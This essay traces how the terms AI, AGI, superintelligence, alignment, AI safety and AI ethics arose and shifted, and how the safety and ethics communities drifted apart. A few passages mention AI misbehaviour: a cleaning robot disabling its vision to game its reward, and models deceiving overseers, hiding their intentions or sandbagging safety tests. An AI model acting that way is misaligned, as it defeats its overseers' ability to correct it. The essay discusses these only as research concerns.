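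Journalists followed the companies in using the name AI. In 2015 MIT Technology Review described deep learning as a reincarnation of "one of the oldest ideas in artificial intelligence", which was true, though AI textbooks had once left it out. Governments adopted the name a little later. In 2017 Canada chose CIFAR to run a national strategy worth C$125 million. CIFAR had supported Hinton's group under the heading of neural computation, but the new programme was called the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy.

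Relabelling also returned. In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups that were generally classed as AI companies, and in about 40% of them it found no evidence that AI mattered to the product. The share was higher in the earlier count of firms in nanotechnology directories, where 82% lacked the technology, but MMC used a looser test.

Some machine learning researchers disliked being called AI researchers again. One was Michael Jordan of the University of California, Berkeley, a leading figure in the field who had been part of the neural network revival since the 1980s. In his 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, he complained that most of what the public called AI was what researchers had called machine learning for decades. He thought the label drew attention to imitating people, when the urgent problems lay in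 large systems that combine data, computers and human decisions.

Jordan's example was an ultrasound scan of his unborn child. A geneticist saw white spots near the heart and put the risk of Down's syndrome at one in twenty. A further test could settle the matter but had about a one in 300 chance of killing the fetus. Jordan found that the statistics linking such spots to Down's syndrome came from a British study made a decade earlier, using a machine with fewer pixels. He concluded that the spots were probably noise. The couple declined the test, and the baby was healthy. A computer that imitated the geneticist would have made the same mistake. Jordan wanted a new branch of engineering to keep track of where such figures came from and whether they still applied.

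Jordan also found it ironic that McCarthy had chosen "artificial intelligence" partly to distance himself from Norbert Wiener, when the statistics and control theory behind the new systems were closer to Wiener's programme than to McCarthy's. He offered "intelligence augmentation" and "intelligent infrastructure" as names for the work he thought mattered more, but neither replaced "AI". His judgement that human-like AI was still very distant has held up less well than his point about the label, since general-purpose language models now do much of what he considered distant.

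### A name for the old ambition

Once "AI" covered spam filters and film recommendations, anyone who wanted to build a machine with the full range of human abilities needed another term for it. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, already existed. Mark Gubrud, a physicist at the University of Maryland, first used it in a paper on military dangers that he presented at a Foresight Institute nanotechnology conference in 1997, but hardly anyone noticed the term. He meant systems that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and do any industrial or military job that otherwise needed human intelligence.

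Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book about machines of this kind with Cassio Pennachin and asked colleagues for a title. Shane Legg, who had worked for him, suggested *Artificial General Intelligence*. Goertzel says he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The book came out in 2007, and a regular AGI conference started in 2008.

AGI is a qualified name, like "molecular nanotechnology", and it had a similar reputation at first. Legg has recalled a great deal of eye-rolling at conferences when he co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to pursue AGI. But DeepMind and then OpenAI attracted money and had results, which Drexler's group mostly lacked, and the term's reputation improved as they succeeded.

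The meaning of AGI also changed as the term became more prominent. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", whereas Gubrud had compared machines with the brain. The definition soon mattered to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, because its rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. In December 2024 the news site *The Information* reported that the two companies had agreed to treat AGI as reached when OpenAI's systems could earn about $100 billion in profits. This was a literal case of capture, though only for the purposes of one contract. Under a revised agreement in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would check any announcement by OpenAI that it had built AGI.

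*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by a Google DeepMind group that included Legg, compared nine definitions of the term and proposed a scale in place of a single threshold. It put ChatGPT at the lowest level, "emerging AGI". The scale made the term more useful for measuring progress, but it also diluted it, because a product already on sale now counted as AGI of a sort.

### From AGI to superintelligence

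The heads of the leading companies then began to distance themselves from the term AGI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that it was imprecise and had gathered science-fiction baggage, and that he preferred "powerful AI". In August 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose charter is mostly about AGI, told CNBC that it was "not a super useful term" because people defined it in different ways.

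Altman's complaint that the term AGI had been diluted was fair, but he also had other reasons to play it down. A contract and a charter both included an AGI threshold, so people could ask with every new model whether OpenAI had crossed it. In January 2025 he had written that the company knew how to build AGI as people traditionally understood it and was turning towards superintelligence.

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. In mid-2025 Meta, formerly Facebook, put its AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs and offered some researchers enormous pay to join. Because Meta introduced the name and the pay together, it is hard to tell whether the name attracted anyone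 the pay alone would not have. Microsoft announced a superintelligence team in November 2025.

People began using the replacement term, "superintelligence", more loosely almost at once. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised "personal superintelligence" that would help people pursue their own goals and be better friends. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, wanted a "humanist superintelligence" that people could keep within limits, and gave medical diagnosis as an early use. A system that excels only at diagnosis would not meet Bostrom's definition.

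The term "AGI" is still in use. In a January 2026 essay called *2026: This is AGI*, the investment firm Sequoia Capital defined it as the ability to figure things out and concluded that AI agents already had it. Weeks earlier, LeCun had argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence because even human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg and Suleyman, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. LeCun had by then decided to leave Meta, and Mitchell introduces him as executive chairman of a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs.

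## From "Friendly AI" to "alignment" and "existential safety"

The American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and his partners founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. He soon came to believe that a machine able to improve its own design could end human civilisation. Researchers who share this worry have called their work "Friendly AI", "alignment", "AI safety" and "existential safety", and they still have no name that all of them accept.

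### The institute that sold its name

Yudkowsky used "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines faster and faster. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used it for accelerating technological change in general. In 2008 he co-founded Singularity University, which taught business and government leaders about new technologies. According to *The Singularity Wars*, a 2013 account by a supporter of the Singularity Institute, the two organisations had almost nothing in common except the word. Some of the university's students had started saying they had been "at Singularity".

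Since 2006 the institute had also run a popular conference, the Singularity Summit. In December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it was buying the Summit and the Singularity Institute brand. The sale was unusual because groups that lose a name to dilution seldom get anything for it. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, said that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000 and that the money would help pay for technical research.

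On 30 January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In its announcement, MIRI (2013) said it had agreed to change its name so that nobody would confuse it with the university. It chose a bland replacement based on market research, in which researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", and warned that its activities might change. MIRI therefore considered it "a feature, not a bug" that the new name did not explain what it did.

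*The Singularity Wars* suggests another advantage, that the institute could "ditch two taboo words at once", the second being "artificial intelligence". Its writer had worked at a software company where even the staff avoided that phrase. But MIRI's announcement does not mention this motive, and the names it gives as sensibly general examples include those of the AI laboratories at Stanford and MIT.

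It is hard to say how the new name affected MIRI. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Muehlhauser's years as director, 2011 to 2015, with a better reputation among donors and closer relations with AI researchers. In the same years, the institute gave up its conference, handed its courses on rational thinking to a separate organisation, and shifted its focus from publicity to mathematics. The shift to mathematics probably mattered more to sceptical computer scientists than the new name did.

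### Why MIRI dropped "Friendly"

MIRI kept calling its subject "Friendly AI" for almost two more years. Yudkowsky had introduced the term in 2001, defining it as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world. The definition covered any technical means of getting good behaviour, but readers sometimes took the term more narrowly. In 2002 Ben Goertzel, who later edited the book *Artificial General Intelligence*, described Friendly AI as one particular approach to giving machines morals. In a later forum discussion, *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, a commenter complained that Yudkowsky seemed to use the term for safe AI in general, while some other writers used it for a particular design he had proposed.

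Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI for many years, has said that "Friendliness" made the problem sound like it was purely about giving a machine good values. A machine with good values could still be dangerous if it misunderstood the world. MIRI also wanted researchers to study how to limit what a machine can do and how to keep it correctable when its designers have made a mistake. Bensinger and his colleagues wanted a more neutral word.

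### Who chose "alignment"?

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, described the problem differently in a November 2014 essay. He argued that the danger lay in a machine competently pursuing the wrong objective, which requires neither malice nor consciousness. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, even if people care a great deal about one of them. For example, a car that minimises journey time without accounting for comfort will take corners as fast as its tyres allow. Russell called the task of preventing such mismatches "the value alignment problem".

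Bensinger recalls in *When was the term "AI alignment" coined?* that Russell suggested "alignment" to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it publicly as the name of the field. MIRI's drafts of a research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. In December, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the finished agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*.

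Another participant in the same forum discussion reports asking Russell about this at an event, where Russell said he had not coined the name. Both accounts could be true, since Russell could have suggested a word without thinking he had invented it. Two other researchers had written about value alignment in 2002, and MIRI's drafts contained phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers" before the switch. The dates fit Bensinger's story, but the evidence for the conversation itself is recollection.

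MIRI left out the word "value" because, Bensinger says, it did not want people to mistake value learning (getting a machine to work out what people value) for the whole problem. Soares and Fallenstein's three main technical sections cover agents that reason reliably, agents that tolerate their designers' errors, and value learning.

Bensinger also thought "value alignment" could suggest that humans and machines each have values and must bring them into agreement. Russell did not mean that either. On the website Edge, he described a household robot that watches its owner make coffee and learns that the owner wants coffee, without wanting any itself. People misunderstood him in other ways too, and in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* he explained that nobody he knew in alignment believed in a single universal set of human values to put into a machine.

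### How the word spread

Yudkowsky explained the choice of "alignment" in *AI alignment* (2015), a reference page he revised until January 2017. The word was meant to suggest pointing an AI in a direction, as engineers must point a rocket they have built. He thought the rival name "control problem" sounded as if the rocket were already heading the wrong way and somebody had to wrestle with it. He disliked "AI safety" because it made good behaviour sound like an optional extra, whereas engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for bridges that stay up.

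In *Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"?*, the researcher known as davidad traces how the term "AI alignment" later spread. Paul Christiano, who would later lead alignment research at OpenAI, used it in 2016 and renamed his blog from "AI Control" to "AI Alignment" within the next two years. In 2018 Rohin Shah started a newsletter on alignment, and the Alignment Forum opened for technical discussion. Wikipedia's editors adopted the word in April 2020, and that October Brian Christian published a popular book, *The Alignment Problem*.

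Russell, meanwhile, drifted away from the term. In a January 2017 talk, he urged AI researchers to work towards "provably beneficial systems" and used "value alignment" only as the heading for one part of the approach (Russell, 2017). The subtitle of his 2019 book refers to "the problem of control", the wording that Yudkowsky had found adversarial. davidad concludes that nearly all current uses of "AI alignment" descend at least partly from MIRI.

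The people who spread the term "alignment" did not agree on its meaning. In 2014 MIRI called a system aligned if it reliably pursued beneficial goals. In MIRI's second agenda, on machine learning, Taylor et al. (2016) used "aligned" as shorthand for aligned with the interests of the system's operators. On Yudkowsky's page, the term covered everything needed to build advanced AI that produces good outcomes.

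Christiano used a much narrower definition, calling an AI aligned with a person if it is *trying* to do what that person wants. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it thinks its owner likes them, when the owner prefers oranges. Christiano would call the assistant aligned but mistaken. He later used "intent alignment" for this meaning, to avoid confusion with the broader one.

Christiano objected that almost everyone in AI believes their own work will help to produce good outcomes, so Yudkowsky's definition could include AI ethics and even research that simply makes machines more capable. He argued that anyone who adopted it could hardly complain when the word's meaning drifted. This seems right. MIRI wanted a broad definition so that researchers would not neglect a useful method, but because the definition excludes no method, its originators have little ground for excluding anyone's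 work.

### "AI safety" as a broader tent

Meanwhile, other researchers were looking for language that mainstream computer scientists would accept. In January 2015 Russell drafted an open letter recommending research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). People could sign the letter without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

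David Krueger, an AI researcher who belonged to the community worried about extinction, thinks "AI safety" served a similar purpose. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, he writes that the term was adopted around 2015 to make the community's concerns respectable by including problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. His example is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

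Much of that paper concerns an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot may knock over a vase because its objective doesn't mention vases. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it may disable its vision. It may also try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. The vase is an example of Russell's neglected variables that is small enough for a graduate student to study. Researchers could run experiments on all of these failures even if they thought superintelligence was absurd.

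Krueger is describing other people's motives, and "Concrete Problems" may have focused on its problems simply because they could be tested. But the broader name, "AI safety", did bring different groups together, and by January 2017 it had become an umbrella term in Rip and Voß's sense. That month, Mallah (2017) combined both of MIRI's agendas with "Concrete Problems" in a single survey of the field, with feedback from Christiano and several MIRI researchers.

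MIRI switched to "alignment" in its drafts in 2014, before this broadening began, so the broadening can't have been the reason. Dilution may explain why the term became popular later. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that "alignment" had recently overtaken "AI safety" and was more specific to the risk of extinction.

### "Existential safety" and "notkilleveryoneism"

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In 2020 Andrew Critch and Krueger published a report called "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (ARCHES). Krueger says people popularised "AI existential safety" to counter the dilution of "AI safety", even though that dilution had seemed useful a few years earlier.

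He gives an example from Britain's government AI institute, where he and Yarin Gal were both founding research directors. Gal described his own field as AI safety but did not apply the label "existential safety" to himself. The qualified name therefore made a real distinction, since a colleague was willing to work under the broad name but not the narrow one. But people easily shorten "AI existential safety" to "AI safety" in conversation, which brings back the original confusion.

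Some researchers objected to the word "safety" itself. *What does it mean for an AGI to be "safe"?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the word encourages people to count a harmless but useless machine as a success. The post's own definition is far from everyday usage, since it would call an AGI safe if deploying it carried no more than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The post prefers "alignment", but notes that this term too is "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill".

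Others wanted to keep "safety". The post *Branding* favoured "AGI safety" over "AI alignment", and one reader replied that "safety" was the more inclusive word. The reader conceded that some leaders might take it as a call for prohibition, as if "gun safety" meant banning guns.

Yudkowsky and others then tried "AI notkilleveryoneism". By Peirce's standard it was an excellent name, since no company would want to advertise a product with it. But it never became the standard term. A glossary, *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control*, describes its use as facetious, and a university could hardly name a department after it. It also doesn't suit people who fear that a hostile AI will seize power but leave survivors. Even a March 2023 post on MIRI's own blog used the old word to explain the new one, writing "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment)".

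*Anti-"FOOM" (stop trying to make your cute pet name the thing)* argues generally against such in-jokes, using the example of "FOOM", another of the community's terms, which means a sudden jump in AI capability. One reader replied that a silly name can work and pointed to "woke", but by the reader's own account, campaigners used that word to rally people *against* something. Critics use "doomer" in much the same way, for people who fear extinction from AI. Most of those people dislike the term, but they have not agreed on a replacement.

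### From preventing takeover to following instructions

The meaning of "alignment" changed most after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next piece of text. It could do many tasks, but it did not reliably follow a plain request. As Krueger explains in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a user who wanted the French for "apple" could start a list of fruits with their translations and let the model continue it. Further training made GPT-3 act as though it wanted to follow instructions, which made it a product that people could use without such tricks.

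Krueger says problems that mainstream researchers had dismissed as nonsense very quickly became central to AI. But many newcomers used "alignment" to mean getting a model to *do* what people want, whereas he and his colleagues had meant getting it to *want* to do so. A model that gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge is misaligned by the newcomers' definition but not by his.

Researchers already in the field took part in this change. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, described models with untruthful, toxic or unhelpful outputs as "not aligned with their users". Christiano co-wrote the paper, and following instructions is fairly close to his definition of alignment, so the newer usage grew partly out of an older one. The term has been diluted more than captured, since companies decide what counts as aligned in their own products but have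 not stopped other researchers from using the word for preventing a takeover.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, a paper for one of the main machine learning conferences, distinguish three meanings now in use.

| Meaning | What researchers want to align | What they want to align it with |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that they can measure on particular tasks | The developer's intentions |
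| Social judiciousness | AI as people actually use it in society | An outside moral or social standard |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals of very advanced AI | Goals that do not lead to a takeover |

Jha and colleagues argue that these aims can conflict. A recommendation system that maximises clicks does what its developer intended, but may leave its users addicted or polarised. Training a model to make fewer things up helps to limit misinformation, but a researcher who fears an AI takeover may object that a model that understands its situation better could be better at deceiving its overseers. Similarly, training a model not to write down objectionable reasoning may teach it to hide its intentions.

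Jha and colleagues conclude that no single idea of alignment can unite the three, but that does not quite follow. A drug can help the heart and harm the kidneys, yet doctors still treat both organs under the name of medicine. The researchers also have not measured how often the conflicts arise. They list as open questions whether reducing invented answers also increases a model's ability to scheme, and whether a better grasp of its situation helps it to underperform deliberately on safety tests. They are more convincing on the practical point that the European Union's AI Act mentions "alignment with human intent" without separating these meanings, although an auditor needs different methods to test for demographic bias than to test whether a model can copy itself.

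### Proposals to split the word

In *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, a writer known as Roko proposed dividing the subject in two. "Aimability" would mean getting an AI to do what its developer or user intends, whether good or bad. "Goalcraft" would mean choosing the goals that lead to the best outcomes. In his informal Twitter polls, respondents were split fairly evenly over which of these "alignment" meant.

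Roko compares the present arrangement to putting engine designers and navigation programmers in one department called "Gud Car Studies". He thinks most technical work on alignment is about aimability, where researchers can improve a measurement and publish a paper. He fears that if the work of choosing goals has no name of its own, unscrupulous people may end up choosing the goals of the most powerful machines.

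The division is less clean than in the car example, because finding the goal and pursuing it can be parts of the same process. In the approach Russell described in 2017, a robot starts out uncertain about people's values, learns about them from people's behaviour and tries to satisfy them. The two new words, like "zettatechnology", also have to be explained before they can save anyone time.

Jha and colleagues recommend qualified names instead, such as "preference alignment" for experiments on whether a model has desirable preferences. They also want conferences to assign different kinds of alignment paper to different groups of reviewers, since a new name would matter more if it determined who reviewed a paper.

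### Money, jobs and confusion

The researchers gained money and standing. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which had published Russell's open letter, awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects, mostly from a donation by Elon Musk. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million over five years to start Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The originators at MIRI shared in the growth. Open Philanthropy gave them $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million over three years in 2017. The later grant was worth about $1.25 million a year, slightly more than the Berkeley centre's.

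The word "alignment" explains little of this early funding. The open letter used the phrase "robust and beneficial", and Berkeley chose "human-compatible". Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had appeared in 2014, deep learning was producing striking results, and Musk was wealthy and worried about AI. Neutral language probably made it easier for universities to accept the grants, but the donors already cared about the problem.

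Later organisations and programmes used the word "alignment" more often. Timelines Wiki lists Anthropic, Redwood Research and Christiano's Alignment Research Center as starting or expanding in 2021. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a "superalignment" team, then disbanded the team within a year. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners offered more than £15 million for alignment research.

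Supporters of the broader names can argue that a word for catastrophic risk could not have become mainstream before the idea did. A narrow name might have kept the field focused on that risk, but also very small. The broader names let sceptics work on related problems, and some of that work serves several purposes. Even Jha and colleagues accept that removing harmful material from training data and having outsiders test models can help with both social harms and AI takeover.

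Krueger argues against the looser use of "alignment" because the resulting misunderstandings all make AI look safer than it is. A company may call its model aligned when it means that the model seems to behave well. Developers shape a model's behaviour by trial and error, much as people train a dog with treats, so they cannot directly tell what its goals are. Krueger calls the task of finding out "the assurance problem" and considers it unsolved. He also points out that a model could be perfectly aligned with a company that cares only about profit.

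The benefits of a broader name probably outweighed its drawbacks in 2015, when the community had little money and few academic allies. The drawbacks grew once companies had products to sell and could benefit from calling them aligned. This is more a judgement about timing than a measured effect, since nobody can observe how the decade would have gone with a narrower name.

Krueger says "AI safety" is again common shorthand for existential safety, although it still covers other concerns and some people now prefer "AI security". A researcher recently told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff." Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

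## "AI ethics", corporate adoption and the division from AI safety

While some researchers looked for a name for work on preventing an AI takeover, others were studying harm AI was already doing. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong about fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men but as many as 35% of darker-skinned women. Most people call this kind of research "AI ethics". By 2018, large technology companies were using the word "ethics" too.

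### Company principles and "ethics washing"

In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI to discuss good practice. Google's subsidiary DeepMind opened an ethics research unit in 2017. Google published principles for AI in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on military drone footage. In March 2019 it announced an outside advisory council, then cancelled it nine days later because employees objected to one member. That year Anna Jobin and two colleagues counted 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI from companies, governments and professional bodies, most of them less than three years old.

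"Ethics" suited companies because nobody is against it and a company that breaks its own principles pays no fine. Critics called this "ethics washing". In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) credits the term to a May 2018 talk by Chris Marsden, a law professor. Wagner argues that politicians unable or unwilling to regulate technology were turning to ethics as the easy option. At one conference, he heard a member of DeepMind's ethics team stress how ethically the company behaved. She blamed the British government for the fact that DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis.

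Wagner was also puzzled by the European Commission's plan to base ethical guidelines for AI on the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. If these were already rights, he asked, why not enforce them? When a right appears only in a guideline, companies can choose whether to respect it, and people whose rights they ignore cannot sue under the guideline. Wagner did not want to give up on ethics, however, and proposed minimum requirements for taking an ethical scheme seriously, including outside participation, independent oversight, and a clear statement of what happens when the scheme conflicts with the law.

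The Commission's guidelines, published in April 2019, became the best-known example of the problem. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, 23 of the 52 experts who wrote them came from companies. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the other 29, had helped to draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit. The final version used neither the term "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". In an article, Metzinger accused industry of using ethical debates "to buy time". The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with him on parts of the guidelines, quotes the accusation with approval.

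Metzinger's verdict was more mixed than the accusation suggests. In *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, a translated extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he calls the guidelines a compromise he is not proud of, but the best in the world on the subject. He dismisses their central phrase, "trustworthy AI", as conceptual nonsense because only people can be trustworthy. Company employees were a minority of the group, so they could not have removed the red lines without others' help or indifference. The ethical debate also did not prevent regulation. In 2024 the European Union passed its AI Act, which bans some of the practices on Metzinger's list, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour. The debate may have delayed the law, but five years is not unusual for European legislation.

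The experts also argued over catastrophic risk. AlgorithmWatch reports that two members, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if the guidelines kept a passage on long-term dangers such as superintelligence. The group reduced the passage to a footnote and added there that many members considered such risks unrealistic. Both sides' concerns fell under the term "ethics", but the members still disagreed about whether to address them in the same document.

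By 2020 some critics had begun to treat ethics itself as the problem. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) criticises both these critics and the companies. She argues that "ethics bashing" reduces moral philosophy to the boards and codes companies set up in its name. She sees moral philosophy as a way of judging between policies, including regulation. Her point is hard to avoid, because anyone who says companies *ought* to answer to a law instead of their own code is making a moral argument.

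In *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, Taylor and Dencik (2020) interviewed activists, scholars and people in industry, and found considerable variation in how firms used ethics. "Ethics washing" therefore describes particular cases better than it describes everything companies did in the name of ethics.

### Google and Timnit Gebru

Google hired Gebru in 2018 to co-lead its Ethical AI team. In 2020 she and several colleagues, some of them outside Google, wrote a paper about large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. They warned that the models used a lot of energy, absorbed prejudice from text on the internet, and wrote so fluently that readers would think they understood language. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for staying, and in December Google ended her employment. The company said it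 had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, said the paper had ignored recent research on reducing these problems. Two months later Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, for moving files out of the company.

Google could decide what counted as "AI ethics" only for its own staff, so it had not captured the term. It also lost more credibility among researchers than the term did. Gebru's paper appeared at the field's main conference in March 2021 and became one of the field's best-known works. The conference suspended Google's sponsorship that month. At the end of the year, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with money from charitable foundations.

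Within Google, control over the work mattered much more than the name. In February 2021 the company put the Ethical AI team into a new centre for "responsible AI", but its managers had as much power as before over what employees published.

### "Responsible AI", "algorithmic justice" and FAccT

Some people in the field already wanted another name before Gebru's dismissal. In August 2019 Rumman Chowdhury, who led work on "Responsible AI" at the consultancy Accenture, wrote on Twitter that the term "ethics" was dead and wished long life to "<some other term>". She was reacting to news that the next conference on fairness, accountability and transparency had received 291 papers, 80% more than the year before. Raicu replied in *The “E” Word* that papers about harm, rights and fairness would still be about ethics whatever their authors called them. Raicu worked at a centre for applied ethics and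 admitted her interest in the matter, but she had a point. Chowdhury's complaint was about the term, and nothing suggests that the research, which was growing quickly, was in trouble.

"Responsible AI" was a safe replacement for companies because it describes how an organisation behaves. A bank can have a responsible AI policy without joining a research field. For the same reason, the term is at least as easy to dilute as "AI ethics". Teams that use the name can also still be broken up. In 2023 Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to work on generative AI products.

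"Algorithmic justice" is much less attractive to companies. Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League in 2016, before her study with Gebru. Asking for justice implies that somebody has done wrong, so few companies would use the phrase in a team's name. That protects the term from capture, but a researcher who needs a company's data may prefer a less accusatory one.

Other researchers used more precise terms than "ethics", naming the qualities they wanted in a system. Their conference on fairness, accountability and transparency used the abbreviation FAT* until 2020, when it became FAccT. The evidence suggests that this was not another escape from a spoiled name, although it happened at the height of the complaints about ethics washing. The conference's full name stayed the same and had never included "ethics". The organisers, ACM FAccT, say that they changed the abbreviation "to support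 greater inclusion" after a year of consultation. They do not say who felt excluded, but "fat" is also a common insult. *The 2020 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency*, a call for papers circulated by Veale, shows that they had already announced a change at the 2019 meeting.

The machine learning conference NIPS had changed its abbreviation to NeurIPS in 2018 for a similar reason. Gizmodo's *NIPS AI Conference Changes Name Following Protests* explains that the old abbreviation was a slur for Japanese people and slang for nipples. Neither conference changed its subject or tried to recover a narrower meaning.

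FAccT's organisers used rules to protect their field. Sponsors must give money without conditions and have no say over the programme. In a January 2019 plan, the organisers committed to welcoming many disciplines but excluded work on "purely hypothetical" problems, since they wanted only problems that were realistic in the near term (ACM FAccT, 2019). This was boundary work in Gieryn's sense, and it left little room for research on the dangers of a future superintelligence.

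### Measuring the distance between ethics and safety

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how far apart the two communities had grown. They collected 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 from four conferences on machine learning and AI, five on language processing, and three, including FAccT, that specialised in ethics or safety. They then searched the papers for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "hate speech". A language model removed papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

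Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of keywords. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75 and count as mixed. They found 2,874 papers purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics, and only 609, or 9.5%, that were mixed. They scored authors in the same way, using all of each author's papers, and mapped who had written with whom. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, compared with the roughly half expected if people chose co-authors without regard to camp.

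Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but this cannot be quite right. By their definitions, someone with only safety papers can never have written with someone who has only ethics papers, because the joint paper would count towards both authors' scores. In fact, 51% of the 4,564 authors were mixed. The published figures for each camp, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, fit the total exactly if every author is assigned to one camp or the other, presumably by which keywords predominate. For every 100 collaborations across the divide, there would then be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 out of 591, or 83.1%, would be within a camp.

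The method itself also creates some of the clustering. Two people who write all their papers together receive the same score, even if they would work with the other camp. Roytburg and Miller checked their results by shuffling the labels among authors, but this also removes the similarity that comes from sharing papers. Shuffling the labels among papers and then scoring the authors again would have been a fairer test.

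Their best-known claim is that about 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics. The detailed results behind it are about authors rather than papers, and show how many of the shortest co-author chains between the two camps pass through the best-connected people.

| Measure | Actual network | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Chains that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
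| Chains that pass through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs of authors within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

A few prolific people connect most research networks, so the top 5% of authors would appear in almost as many of the chains even if the labels did not reflect a real division. The five-step result is better evidence of a divide. However, only 15.0% of pairs within ethics were that close, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly better connected to safety researchers than to one another.

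Counting keywords can show that two groups use different vocabularies, but not that the vocabularies keep them apart. A researcher who replaces "algorithmic audit" with "interpretability" may move from ethics to safety in the count without changing any experiments. The keyword lists put "transparency" under ethics and "AI transparency" under safety. Separate training, separate funders, and rules like FAccT's could produce the same divide even if everyone called the work "AI safety". Following the same researchers before and after two programmes merged under one name would reveal more about the name's effect.

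### The distraction argument

Many ethics researchers keep their distance from AI safety because they think talk of extinction takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. This "distraction argument" became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes deeply felt criticism from researchers who thought the letter ignored harm the industry was already doing. Roytburg and Miller list broad support for a moratorium as common ground between the camps, which seems to overstate their agreement.

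Some critics add that fear of extinction benefits AI companies because it makes their products sound powerful, which helps them attract investors and recruits, and because it gives regulators something to discuss besides copyright and surveillance. Bristow and colleagues accept that the fear benefits companies, but point out that this does not make the fear unfounded.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp criticise longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of preventing extinction, and extinction would prevent a trillion future lives. The expected benefit is ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive, so on this view no present injustice can outweigh it. They conclude that the two approaches will stay "structurally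 at odds" as long as the calculation always favours one of them. They also note that the probability is only an opinion, since nobody can observe repeated extinctions.

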